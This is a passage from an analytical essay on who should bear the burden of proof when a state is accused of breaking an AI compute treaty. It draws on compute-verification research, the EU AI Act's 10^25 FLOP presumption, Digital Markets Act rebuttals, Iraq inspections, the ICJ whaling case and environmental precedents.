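The calculation assumes that falsely reported hours fail the check and accurately reported ones pass, but neither is certain. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might fake records of training it never did in a way that survives re-running, and that inspectors would need further tests to catch this. Accurate records may fail because of rounding differences. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as difficult on systems optimised for speed. It proposes comparing gradients, the adjustments that training makes to a model's numbers, and accepting differences within a margin set by experiment. If 1 per cent of accurately reported hours still failed, an innocent agency would have about an 8 per cent chance of at least one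 failure when eight hours were checked. A tribunal should therefore treat a single mismatch as a reason to check more hours.

The state would also have to let its code and data onto machines that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that the accuser supply and secure the machines, while the accused state controls what information leaves the building.

A successful check would show that the agency trained the model it declared. It would not show that the agency's other chips were idle.

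### A record made by the hardware

A device that recorded everything the chips did could help with this second point. Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes network taps that copy the data entering and leaving servers. The taps send the accuser only hashes, and the accused state keeps the data. In a dispute, the accuser chooses some of the hashes at random, and the state must enter the matching data into a sealed computer system. The system checks the data against the treaty's rules and releases only an answer in a form both sides have agreed on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar recording device.

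With such a record, the weather agency could show which jobs used the chips at the time of the disputed run, including jobs it had not declared, without asking anyone to trust its own logs. But the taps would have to be in place before the run, so they could not help a state accused over an unmonitored site. The accuser would also need assurance that no cables bypassed the taps.

Cankaya acknowledges that a failed hash does not show whether a stray particle flipped a bit in memory, the checking software made a mistake, or somebody cheated. False accusations will destroy the agreement if the accuser treats every fault as cheating, but the record will not deter a state that can dismiss every mismatch as a fault. Cankaya wants the parties to measure typical faults in advance and agree on an investigation that would attribute each mismatch to error or malice. Some mismatches may never be explained,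 so a treaty would still need a rule for which side loses in those cases.

### How soon the methods could work

Baker and colleagues expected in 2025 that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews would be useful sooner than monitoring devices. They need little new technology, and a large AI project gives inspectors many people to talk to. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, for example, and Meta credited 529 to Llama 3. However, these methods are better at exposing a violation than at clearing an innocent state, because staff who report no wrongdoing may be staying silent out of loyalty or fear.

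Baker and colleagues judged that a state could probably circumvent the technical monitoring methods until research had made substantial progress. Security features inside chips offer the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such features from Intel and AMD in 2024 alone. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion. Separate sensors would avoid that expense, but precise monitoring could require millions of them. Even then, some honest states might be unable to account for all their computation. Baker and colleagues propose reducing this risk by using realistic estimates of chip efficiency and helping operators reach them.

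Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They conclude that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might build and deploy devices outside the chips within months if they concentrated on it. They reach these conclusions even though they deliberately assume difficult conditions, such as rapid algorithmic progress and training spread across many small sites. But the five-year timeline depends on political will, and no government has committed to such an effort.

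Work from 2026 does not suggest that the tools are ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates both proof-of-training and tamper-proof recording hardware as needing research and development. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published in November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They describe the mechanisms as varying in maturity and call for more research and testing before the two countries settle on practical arrangements.

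A state could defend itself today with a permit, a chip count, or a model and code that it was willing to disclose. A defence that depended on proving something about secret work would probably fail, even if the state were telling the truth.

### Proving a negative

A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one is much harder. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. A government can explain what one research team does, but it cannot easily show that no other team is doing something forbidden.

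Harack and colleagues describe three ways in which inspectors deal with this. Inspectors concentrate on declared sites and people, which a state can make specific claims about, and search separately for anything the state left out. They also use compute accounting to limit how much compute a hidden run could use, though this fails if the state makes chips in secret.

The breadth of the presumption therefore affects how hard it is to rebut. If a state claims that a particular cluster did not train a general-purpose model between March and June, inspectors could check by going through everything the cluster did in that period. Proving that nobody in the country trained one is practically impossible. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an approach in which inspectors verify all computing power above the threshold, which comes close to requiring that broader proof. A fair presumption would require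 the state to answer only for a named site and period.

Even the narrower proof can reveal secrets. Daley argues that a series of harmless-looking compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of broken chips could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Daley therefore thinks better monitoring could make states less willing to accept it. He wants systems that separate the compliance result from all other information and let the inspected state check what the other side collected and kept, but he doubts this can be done completely.

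Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights (its internal numbers) or its data. An article on Lawfare likewise predicts that such techniques will let the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI treaty without giving up their secrets. However, *OVIG* notes that such proofs remain expensive and hard to use for routine training of large models.

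Cryptographic proofs that took less computation would weaken Daley's argument for computations that a state has declared, because the accuser would learn only whether each one was legal. They would help less with undeclared computations. A proof that the weather agency trained a forecasting model doesn't rule out that it trained something else next door. To rule that out, inspectors would still need to know about the building, the chips and the power supply, which is the information Daley expects governments to protect. A smaller version of this problem arises in trade law, where Article 34 of the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property requires courts that reverse the burden of proof to consider the defendant's interest in protecting its secrets.

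### Iraq's missing weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to prove that it no longer had certain weapons. UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave it 15 days to declare all its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and required it to let inspectors supervise their destruction. The ban on its exports would end only when the Council agreed that it had complied, so any remaining doubt counted against Iraq.

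That summer Iraq secretly destroyed many undeclared weapons. No inspectors were present, and Iraq later had few records to prove what it had done. It also denied until 1995 that it had ever had an offensive biological weapons programme.

In November 2002, Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply with its disarmament obligations and 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration". Iraq submitted about 12,000 pages. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Council in January 2003 that most of the declaration repeated earlier documents and that it did not seem to resolve the open questions. For example, Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document put the number at 13,000. The 6,500 missing bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

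Blix warned in February against assuming that this agent existed, but said that if it did not, Iraq should present credible evidence of that. Iraq had little evidence left to present. It proposed measuring the remains of anthrax at a site where it said it had dumped its stock, and Blix replied that the results would still be open to interpretation. The United States and its allies invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that it had found a small number of old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

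Iraq's failure to account for its weapons was poor evidence that it still had them. Cankaya cites the intelligence failure over Iraq as a warning against escalating a dispute because of ambiguous technical signs. An innocent developer that kept its records for only a few days would similarly be unable to answer an accusation made a month later. A treaty with a presumption would therefore have to say how long developers must keep their evidence.

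But Iraq's case does not show that an honest, cooperative state would fail. Iraq had possessed and used chemical weapons, lied about its biological programme and obstructed inspectors for years. Harack and colleagues attribute some of this obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear that foreign powers would use what inspectors learned about his security forces to attack his regime. Inspectors therefore had good reason to doubt Iraq's word, but a compute presumption could apply to a state with no history of cheating.

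Resolution 1441 also required more than a rule under which an unexplained gap is a breach. Under its wording, false statements or omissions were a further material breach when combined with a failure to cooperate, so an incomplete declaration was not enough by itself.

### The whaling case

The ICJ required less than proof of a negative in *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014). A moratorium prohibits commercial whaling, but the 1946 whaling convention allows states to issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Under its JARPA II programme, Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks each season. Australia argued that this was commercial whaling in disguise.

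The court asked whether the design and implementation of Japan's programme were reasonable in relation to its stated scientific aims, and it looked to Japan to explain them. It did not simply accept Japan's description of the programme, but it declined to judge the officials' motives or the value of the science.

Japan's explanations were weak. It had roughly doubled its minke whale sample size from an earlier programme without giving clear reasons. Japan's own expert, Lars Walløe, conceded that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they chose their sample sizes. Japan had not properly examined whether it could get some of the data without killing whales. It killed far fewer whales than planned, and no humpbacks, but did not change its aims. It could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme. By 12 votes to 4, the court found that the permits were not for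 scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

Judge Hisashi Owada objected that the majority had made Japan prove that its programme was reasonable, when Australia should have had to prove that it was not. Judge Ronny Abraham also dissented, and thought the court had approached Japan with suspicion when it should have presumed good faith. The wording of the judgment supports Owada, because the majority concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that the programme was reasonable, which means the remaining doubt counted against Japan.

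Under a similar test, the weather agency would have to explain why forecasting needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP, whether it had considered a smaller model, and what forecasts or research the project had produced. It could answer most of these questions without revealing its model's weights, and it would not have to prove that the model was safe or had no hidden purpose. Baker and colleagues suggest a rough check of this kind. They would be suspicious, for example, if a major AI company claimed to have spent $1 billion of computation on weather simulations.

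The reasonableness test has a serious limitation in a compute dispute, where the parties may disagree about what the state did. Australia and Japan broadly agreed on how many whales Japan had killed and what it had done with them, but an accuser here may suspect that the whole project is a cover. A well-designed forecasting plan would not prove that anyone had followed it. The test therefore suits open projects, or cases in which re-running has already confirmed what the state trained.

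### Standards of proof and deadlines

The table compares possible standards for rebuttal in a case where the tribunal has heard all the evidence and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the agency's model is not general-purpose. The 75 per cent standard is only an illustration.

| Standard for rebuttal | What the agency must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some credible evidence | Support its account; the accuser must then show that a breach is more likely than not | Agency wins |
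| Reasonable explanation | Show that the run's design and size fit its stated aim | Depends on the explanation |
| More likely than not | Convince the tribunal that its account is probably true | Agency wins |
| Clear and convincing, set at 75 per cent | Convince the tribunal that its account is highly likely | Agency loses |
| Conclusive proof | Remove all reasonable doubt | Agency loses |

Strong evidence would make the choice of standard less important. Suppose the tribunal starts by thinking it 30 per cent likely that the agency hid a general-purpose model in its training record. If all eight re-run hours match the record, and faking them is not feasible, that probability falls below 2 per cent and the agency easily meets the 75 per cent standard. Until re-running works reliably, a high standard would mainly penalise states that cannot disclose their work. With today's tools, a treaty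 could fairly require those states to prove not much more than that their account is more likely true than not.

A short deadline can raise the standard in practice, because it excludes evidence that takes time to gather. Permits, hashes and chip registers exist before the accusation, so a state could produce them within the five days that the MIRI draft allows. Eight hours of re-running could also be done in that time, but only if a trusted cluster already existed and the parties had agreed on access. On 7 March 2003, Blix told the Security Council that resolving Iraq's main remaining disarmament tasks would take months, but the invasion began 13 days later.

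Accusers have reasons to hurry too. Daley points out that discovering a banned run after the model has been trained and copied is too late to serve as a warning. Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps that could give both sides some protection. The accuser would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspect site more closely, and then request more intrusive access. In extreme cases it could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. This would have a high economic cost and would not help if the model already existed, but it would stop a run in progress, so the state could have weeks to assemble its evidence.

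Refusing to answer is different from offering inconclusive evidence. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume a violation from the refusal, as nuclear inspectors may, or treat the refusal itself as a procedural breach. The second option would let the other parties penalise a state for withholding evidence without declaring that it had trained a prohibited model.

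## The European Union's compute presumption

The closest rule in force to such a treaty presumption is in the EU's AI Act. It applies to companies, and a company that fails to rebut it has not broken any law. The Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is a company or other body that puts a model on the EU market under its own name. A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would reach that figure in about 29 days.

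The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules. The presumption requires two basic facts, that the model is general-purpose and that its training compute exceeded the threshold. The weather agency's run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would be below the threshold. Even a run ten times larger would not raise the presumption, because a model that only forecasts the weather is not general-purpose.

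The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP fails this test because it generates none of these outputs. A speech-transcription model trained with the same amount of compute passes, but the guidelines still exclude it if transcribing is all it does well.

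According to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick of the draft and final guidelines, the earlier draft proposed a rebuttable presumption that a model was general-purpose, with a threshold of about 10^22 FLOP. The final guidelines raise the threshold to 10^23 and call it an "indicative criterion", which permits but does not require the inference that a model is general-purpose. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the Act should not cover models like the smaller ones among its examples, which universities and research non-profits had trained.

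### Article 52 step by step

Under the European Commission's *Article 52* text, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. *Recital 112*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains that providers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power well in advance. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total before the main training run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the model's compute for as long as it develops the model. In the notification, the provider gives the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains the calculation.

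The provider may attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Under the guidelines, the provider should submit test scores, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and is strongly advised to add details such as the model's design, size and training data. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the provider of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance of rebutting the presumption than the provider of one trained with 10^26.

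Most providers would presumably argue that their model is not among the most advanced. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that, to be classified, a model must not only have high-impact capabilities but also pose a systemic risk as the Act separately defines it. On that reading, a provider could concede that its model is among the most advanced and still contest the classification. The guidelines leave some room for this, but they do not let a provider rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that the underlying risk still exists and needs continuous management.

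The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments. It is not entirely clear how much the provider has to prove. The guidelines give the provider the "burden of adducing evidence", which sounds like Thayer's rule, but they also require arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated where the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks, which is closer to Morgan's rule. Neither text specifies what happens if the arguments are well supported but leave the Commission undecided. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

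Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider's extra duties apply in the meantime, even if the Commission later accepts the arguments. After acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if its information turns out to have been misleading, and the Commission may then reverse its decision.

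The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The provider of a designated model may request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model entered the class through the compute presumption. This is odd, because the class consists of models that match the most advanced ones. A model can fall well behind its competitors within a year or two, but its training compute will always exceed 10^25 FLOP.

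### Extra duties

Under Article 55, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider of a classified model must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. If the model is open-source, classification also removes some of the provider's exemptions. The provider can still sell the model, and classification is not a finding of wrongdoing.

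A provider is in breach only if it fails to notify the Commission or neglects its duties. The Commission began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

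Article 55 also contains a presumption in the provider's favour. A provider that follows an official European technical standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. No provider can use this yet, because the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). A compute treaty could include a similar clause, so that a state that followed an agreed monitoring procedure would be presumed to comply.

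### No public rebuttal so far

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class, but no official list appears to be public. Unofficial counts conflict. Tech Jacks Solutions cited Epoch AI for a count of 12 "notable" models above the threshold in April 2026, but its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the number above 30. A month of new releases is unlikely to explain the difference, so the counts probably used different criteria. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the coming months.

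No provider is publicly known to have contested the presumption, and the Commission has published no decision on such a case. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicted that the threshold would matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it offers a definite cutoff where the rest of the Act is vague. The lack of public challenges fits that prediction but is weak evidence for it. Providers may have submitted arguments in confidence, and the Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old. A provider contesting the presumption would also usually have to argue that its model was not among the world's best, which few would want to tell their investors.

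Like any fixed threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models, this one becomes less accurate each year. The guidelines confirm that the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" rises as the best models improve, but the threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP. At the recent growth rate, the largest training run of 2023 would be about 1 per cent of the size of the largest in 2026. A growing share of the models above the threshold will therefore be well behind the most advanced ones. Their providers should find the presumption easier to rebut, but the Commission makes this harder by demanding arguments that "manifestly" undermine it.

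Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism, which suggests they did not think Article 52 provided an adequate one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically.

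The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the priorities, but Bertuzzi found in April that the Commission had not committed to an update. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law that amended much of the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, did not change the text of Articles 51 or 52.

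The Commission also depends on providers to report their own compute honestly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to build the capacity to verify these figures. Without that capacity, the Commission might not detect a provider that understates its compute to avoid the presumption.

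### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, contains a similar presumption with a longer record. The DMA imposes duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, provide an important gateway between businesses and users, and hold an entrenched and durable position.

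Article 3 presumes all of this if the company and its service are large enough. The company must have had an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and must offer the same service in at least three member states. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

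The DMA lets a company contest the presumptions with "sufficiently substantiated arguments", a phrase that reappears in the AI Act. The Commission may reject arguments that do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions. If the arguments meet that test, it can open a market investigation, which it tries to finish within five months. Article 52 of the AI Act does not contain the word "manifestly", so the Commission appears to have borrowed the test in its guidelines from the DMA. The AI Act has no second stage like the market investigation, so the test may decide the whole case.

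Companies have rebutted the DMA's presumption several times. In September 2023 the Commission accepted at once that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not gatekeeper services despite their size. It opened investigations into Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing search engine, Edge browser and Microsoft Advertising. Microsoft had presented its services as challengers to much larger rivals. In February 2024 the Commission decided not to designate any of the four. Apple and Microsoft remained gatekeepers for other products, but the DMA's duties did not apply to these four services during the investigations.

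ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, failed to rebut the presumption that it was a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission designated it in September 2023 without a market investigation, and ByteDance sued. In *ByteDance v Commission*, the General Court (2024), the EU's second-highest court, upheld the designation. ByteDance had argued that its market value came mainly from its business in China and so did not reflect its impact in Europe. The court found that this value, together with TikTok's many European users, showed that the company had the financial strength and potential to make money from those users.

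ByteDance also pointed out that many TikTok users had accounts on rival platforms, and described itself as a challenger to Meta and Google. The court accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but it had since grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram in the EU, even though Meta and Google had launched competing short-video services. The court found that ByteDance's evidence did not call the presumptions into question with the required high degree of plausibility. According to LexBlog, ByteDance complained that the Commission had wrongly rejected some arguments because they were not expressed in figures. The court dismissed the appeal in full, including separate complaints about ByteDance's rights of defence and equal treatment.

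These cases show that companies can overcome a presumption based on size when other facts clearly contradict it. Bing was large in absolute terms but tiny compared with Google, and anyone could check this. A provider contesting the AI Act's presumption would have similar evidence, because it could compare its model's test scores with those of the leading models. A state accused of hiding a prohibited run would have no comparable public evidence of what its chips had been doing.

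### When the accused is a state

A treaty that copied the wording of Article 51(2) could have very different effects. An AI company loses little by notifying the Commission, since notification leads to duties but failing to notify can lead to a fine. If a treaty presumed a breach from a declared compute figure, a state that declared the figure would be supplying the main evidence against itself. A state that wanted to hide a breach would understate the figure or not declare the training run, so the presumption would apply mostly to states that had been honest.

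Mistakes would also be more serious under a treaty. If the Commission wrongly classifies a model, the provider pays for some unnecessary tests and security. If a treaty body wrongly finds a state in breach, that state may face sanctions or, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an attack on its data centres. Requiring evidence with a high degree of plausibility is reasonable when a party that fails to provide it only has to follow extra rules. If a treaty body applied the same standard, it could find a state in breach even when the state was probably innocent.

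The AI Act's timing would be equally harsh if applied to states. Providers must comply with their duties while the Commission considers their arguments, so a state would similarly count as a violator until it cleared itself. It would be fairer to impose extra monitoring during the dispute and decide only at the end whether the state had breached the treaty.

Companies can also give evidence to the Commission more safely than a state could give it to a treaty body. The Commission must protect trade secrets, it does not compete with the providers, and a provider that disagrees with a decision can go to court, as ByteDance did. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state's main rival would help judge its evidence, and the state would have no court to appeal to. The AI Act also avoids the most sensitive cases by excluding AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.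 A compute treaty could hardly do the same, because secret military projects are among the things its parties would most want to detect.

Treaty drafters could borrow both the AI Act's presumption and the consequence it triggers. A run above the threshold would then count as needing supervision unless the state showed otherwise, and the state would breach the treaty only by refusing supervision. The weather agency would have to admit inspectors and answer their questions, which is a tolerable burden if the presumption is mistaken. But this rule would not prohibit any model, so governments that wanted a ban would still have to decide who must prove that a state had trained a banned one.

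## Reversed burdens in environmental law

Some environmental agreements ban an activity unless the state or company behind it shows that it is harmless. Such a ban is closer to a presumption of breach than the AI Act's extra duties are. The agreements apply a strong form of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible damage. Some texts expressly assign the burden of proof, which the principle alone does not do. Where a text does not assign it, international courts have left the burden on the complaining state.

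### Dumping waste at sea

In November 1987 the North Sea countries agreed to ban the dumping of harmful industrial waste from the end of 1989. Britain and three other countries thought the evidence showed that dumping certain wastes did no harm and could be better than the alternatives, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1987). The agreement therefore exempted material that was inert or that a country could show to be harmless to the sea.

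In 1989 the Oslo Commission, which administered the region's dumping treaty, turned this exception into its Prior Justification Procedure. A plan to dump industrial waste triggered the procedure. The country then had to show both that it had no practical way to dispose of the waste on land and that the waste did not harm the marine environment, as Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher explained in Hansard (1989). Even safe waste could therefore fail the test if a treatment plant could take it.

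Britain submitted three wastes totalling 51,000 tonnes a year (Hansard, 1989). Most of this was watery residue from making paracetamol. The rest was wash water from an asthma drug and a salt solution from a chemical used in paint and soap. The agriculture minister told Parliament that ministers had to complete the procedure before licensing any dumping (Hansard, 1989). The exception did not last long. Thatcher's government was already trying to end sea disposal, and countries had phased out industrial dumping in the North-east Atlantic by the end of 1995 (FishBase, *Oslo Commission*).

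The global rules on dumping at sea changed more slowly. The 1972 *London Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes* banned the wastes on one list and required a special permit for those on another. Everything else needed only a general permit, so a new, unlisted chemical could be dumped fairly easily. The 1996 *London Dumping Protocol* reversed this default. Its parties must ban the dumping of everything except a short list of materials, such as dredged sediment, fish waste and old ships, and even these need a permit. If nobody knows enough about a waste to assess its effects, the authorities must refuse the permit.

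The protocol is a binding treaty that entered into force in March 2006, according to the IMO's *1996 Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution* (1996). It replaces the convention in relations between states that belong to both, according to the treaty database Ecolex.

The protocol's list is a safe harbour, a class of activity that a rule exempts in advance. A company whose waste is not on the list cannot get permission by proving that the waste is harmless, as it could have tried to do under the Oslo procedure. It has to persuade governments to change the list. Governments amended it in November 2006 to add carbon dioxide captured for storage under the seabed. A compute treaty that exempted weather forecasting in the same way would spare the weather agency from proving anything about its model's purpose. But developers of a harmless kind of model that the drafters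 had not thought of would have to wait for an amendment.

### The World Charter for Nature

Paragraph 11 of the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) sorts activities by risk. People should avoid those likely to cause irreversible damage and assess the consequences of those that may disturb nature. Under paragraph 11(b), activities likely to pose a significant risk require an exhaustive examination, and their proponents must demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. Where the potential adverse effects "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed".

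Taken literally, that last clause would stop most large projects, because nobody fully understands the effects of, for example, a new dam. It also undercuts the clause before it, since a proponent could prove that the benefits outweighed every known danger and still be refused because one effect was not fully understood.

Governments never had to apply this rule, because the charter is a General Assembly resolution and does not bind states. It calls on them to reflect its principles in their own laws, subject to their sovereignty over natural resources, and it set up no body to judge whether a proponent had demonstrated enough. The Rio Declaration of 1992, also non-binding, is milder. It provides that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This encourages governments to act on incomplete evidence but does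 not require a project's proponent to prove anything.

### The driftnet moratorium

By 1989 more than a thousand vessels were fishing the high seas with driftnets, some over 48 kilometres long, which also entangled seabirds and marine mammals. *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 44/225* (1989) recommended moratoria on all such fishing by 30 June 1992. A region could avoid or lift its moratorium if the countries concerned jointly made a "statistically sound analysis" and, based on it, took effective conservation measures to prevent unacceptable impact.

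The driftnet moratorium works much like a rebuttable presumption. The basic fact is the use of large driftnets, the presumed fact is unacceptable harm, and the rebuttal is the joint analysis and conservation measures. Because the analysis had to be joint, a fishing nation could not rebut the presumption with its own data alone, and a neighbour could keep the moratorium in place by rejecting the nation's conclusions. A compute treaty that required the accused state and its rival to agree on the evidence would let the rival block a rebuttal in the same way.

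Scientists reviewed joint data from the North Pacific in June 1991. That December the UN General Assembly (1991) noted that some members had reviewed the best available data and "failed to conclude that this practice has no adverse impact". It added that the evidence had not shown that the impact could be "fully prevented". The 1989 test had required countries to prevent only unacceptable impact, so the standard for rebuttal rose after the fishing nations had begun gathering evidence. The Assembly called for a global moratorium by the end of 1992 and accepted that it would hurt the communities that depended on the fishery.

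Neither resolution was legally binding, and some fleets expanded their driftnet fishing after the first one. But driftnet fishing in the South Pacific stopped before its July 1991 deadline, and by 1994 governments were welcoming substantial progress worldwide, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Large-Scale Pelagic Drift-Net Fishing and Its Impact on the Living Marine Resources*. The fleets were also under pressure from a treaty against long driftnets in the South Pacific, which had entered into force in May 1991.

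### French nuclear tests in the Pacific

In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to reverse the burden of proof, although no text expressly reversed it. France had announced eight more underground nuclear tests at Mururoa and Fangataufa, two Pacific atolls where it had already exploded 134 devices underground. New Zealand tried to reopen a case it had brought in 1973, when France was still testing in the atmosphere.

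The New Zealand Government's *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995) gave two reasons why France should have to prove that its nuclear tests were safe. The first was access to evidence: New Zealand accepted that a complainant normally has the burden of proof, but argued that this changes when the other side controls the evidence, as France largely did. The second was precaution, because damage may be beyond repair before a complainant can prove that it will happen. New Zealand therefore argued that France had to show in advance that no radioactive material would enter the sea, and even that France would have to prove it did not need an environmental impact assessment.

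New Zealand claimed a much lighter burden for itself, saying it needed only a prima facie case that France was breaking the law, according to the International Court of Justice's *Request for an Examination of the Situation in Accordance with Paragraph 63* (1995). France replied that the old case was closed, but it also submitted data to show that the tests were harmless. According to France's figures, radioactivity at Mururoa was less than a third of the level in New Zealand.

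The International Court of Justice never decided who had the burden of proof. It dismissed the request by 12 votes to 3 because its 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests, which France had not resumed.

In his dissent from the International Court of Justice (1995) order, Judge Christopher Weeramantry wrote that the reversed burden was "sufficiently well established in international law" for the court to apply. He stressed that France had all the relevant information. He also cited an express reversal of the burden that France had accepted in a 1992 treaty on the North-east Atlantic, though it covered dumping in a different ocean. France and Britain had to report studies showing that dumping less dangerous radioactive waste there would not endanger people or marine life if they wanted to keep that option. Weeramantry did not rely on the reversed burden, because he thought New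 Zealand had made a prima facie case under the ordinary rule.

France stopped testing in January 1996 after six of the eight planned explosions. An international study organised by the IAEA reported in 1998 that the radioactive material people could encounter at the atolls was too slight to affect their health. Under New Zealand's rule, France would have had to produce such evidence before the tests. Reversing the burden would have delayed a programme that did little measurable harm, although nobody outside France could have known that in 1995.

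### Southern bluefin tuna and the MOX plant

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) faced similar arguments in *Southern Bluefin Tuna* (1999). Japan had started an experimental fishing programme on top of its last agreed quota and said the catches would show whether the tuna stock was recovering. Australia and New Zealand feared that the programme would deplete the stock further and asked the tribunal to stop it until arbitrators could hear the case.

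ITLOS said that it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but it still told all three countries to keep to their last agreed catch limits and to count any experimental fishing toward those limits, unless the others agreed otherwise. In practice, the uncertainty counted against the extra fishing, as it would have under a reversed burden. But the tribunal asked both sides to act with "prudence and caution" and did not announce a new rule of proof. The order was temporary, and a year later the arbitrators decided that they had no jurisdiction and revoked it.

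Ireland asked for an explicit reversal of the burden of proof in the dispute over Britain's MOX plant, which made nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium at Sellafield on the Irish Sea. According to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *The MOX Plant Case* (2001), Ireland wanted arbitrators to bar Britain from operating the plant until it was shown that this would involve no deliberate discharge of radioactive material into that sea. In the meantime, it asked the tribunal to suspend the plant's authorisation. In its response, the United Kingdom (2001) raised the burden of proof as a separate point from what it called the weakness of Ireland's case.

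ITLOS did not suspend the authorisation. Instead, it told the two countries to consult each other and exchange information about the possible consequences for the Irish Sea (Hansard, 2001). The dispute ended years later without a ruling on whether Britain had broken the law, which *The Epilogue in the MOX Plant Dispute* (2011) criticises as a waste of resources that delivered no justice.

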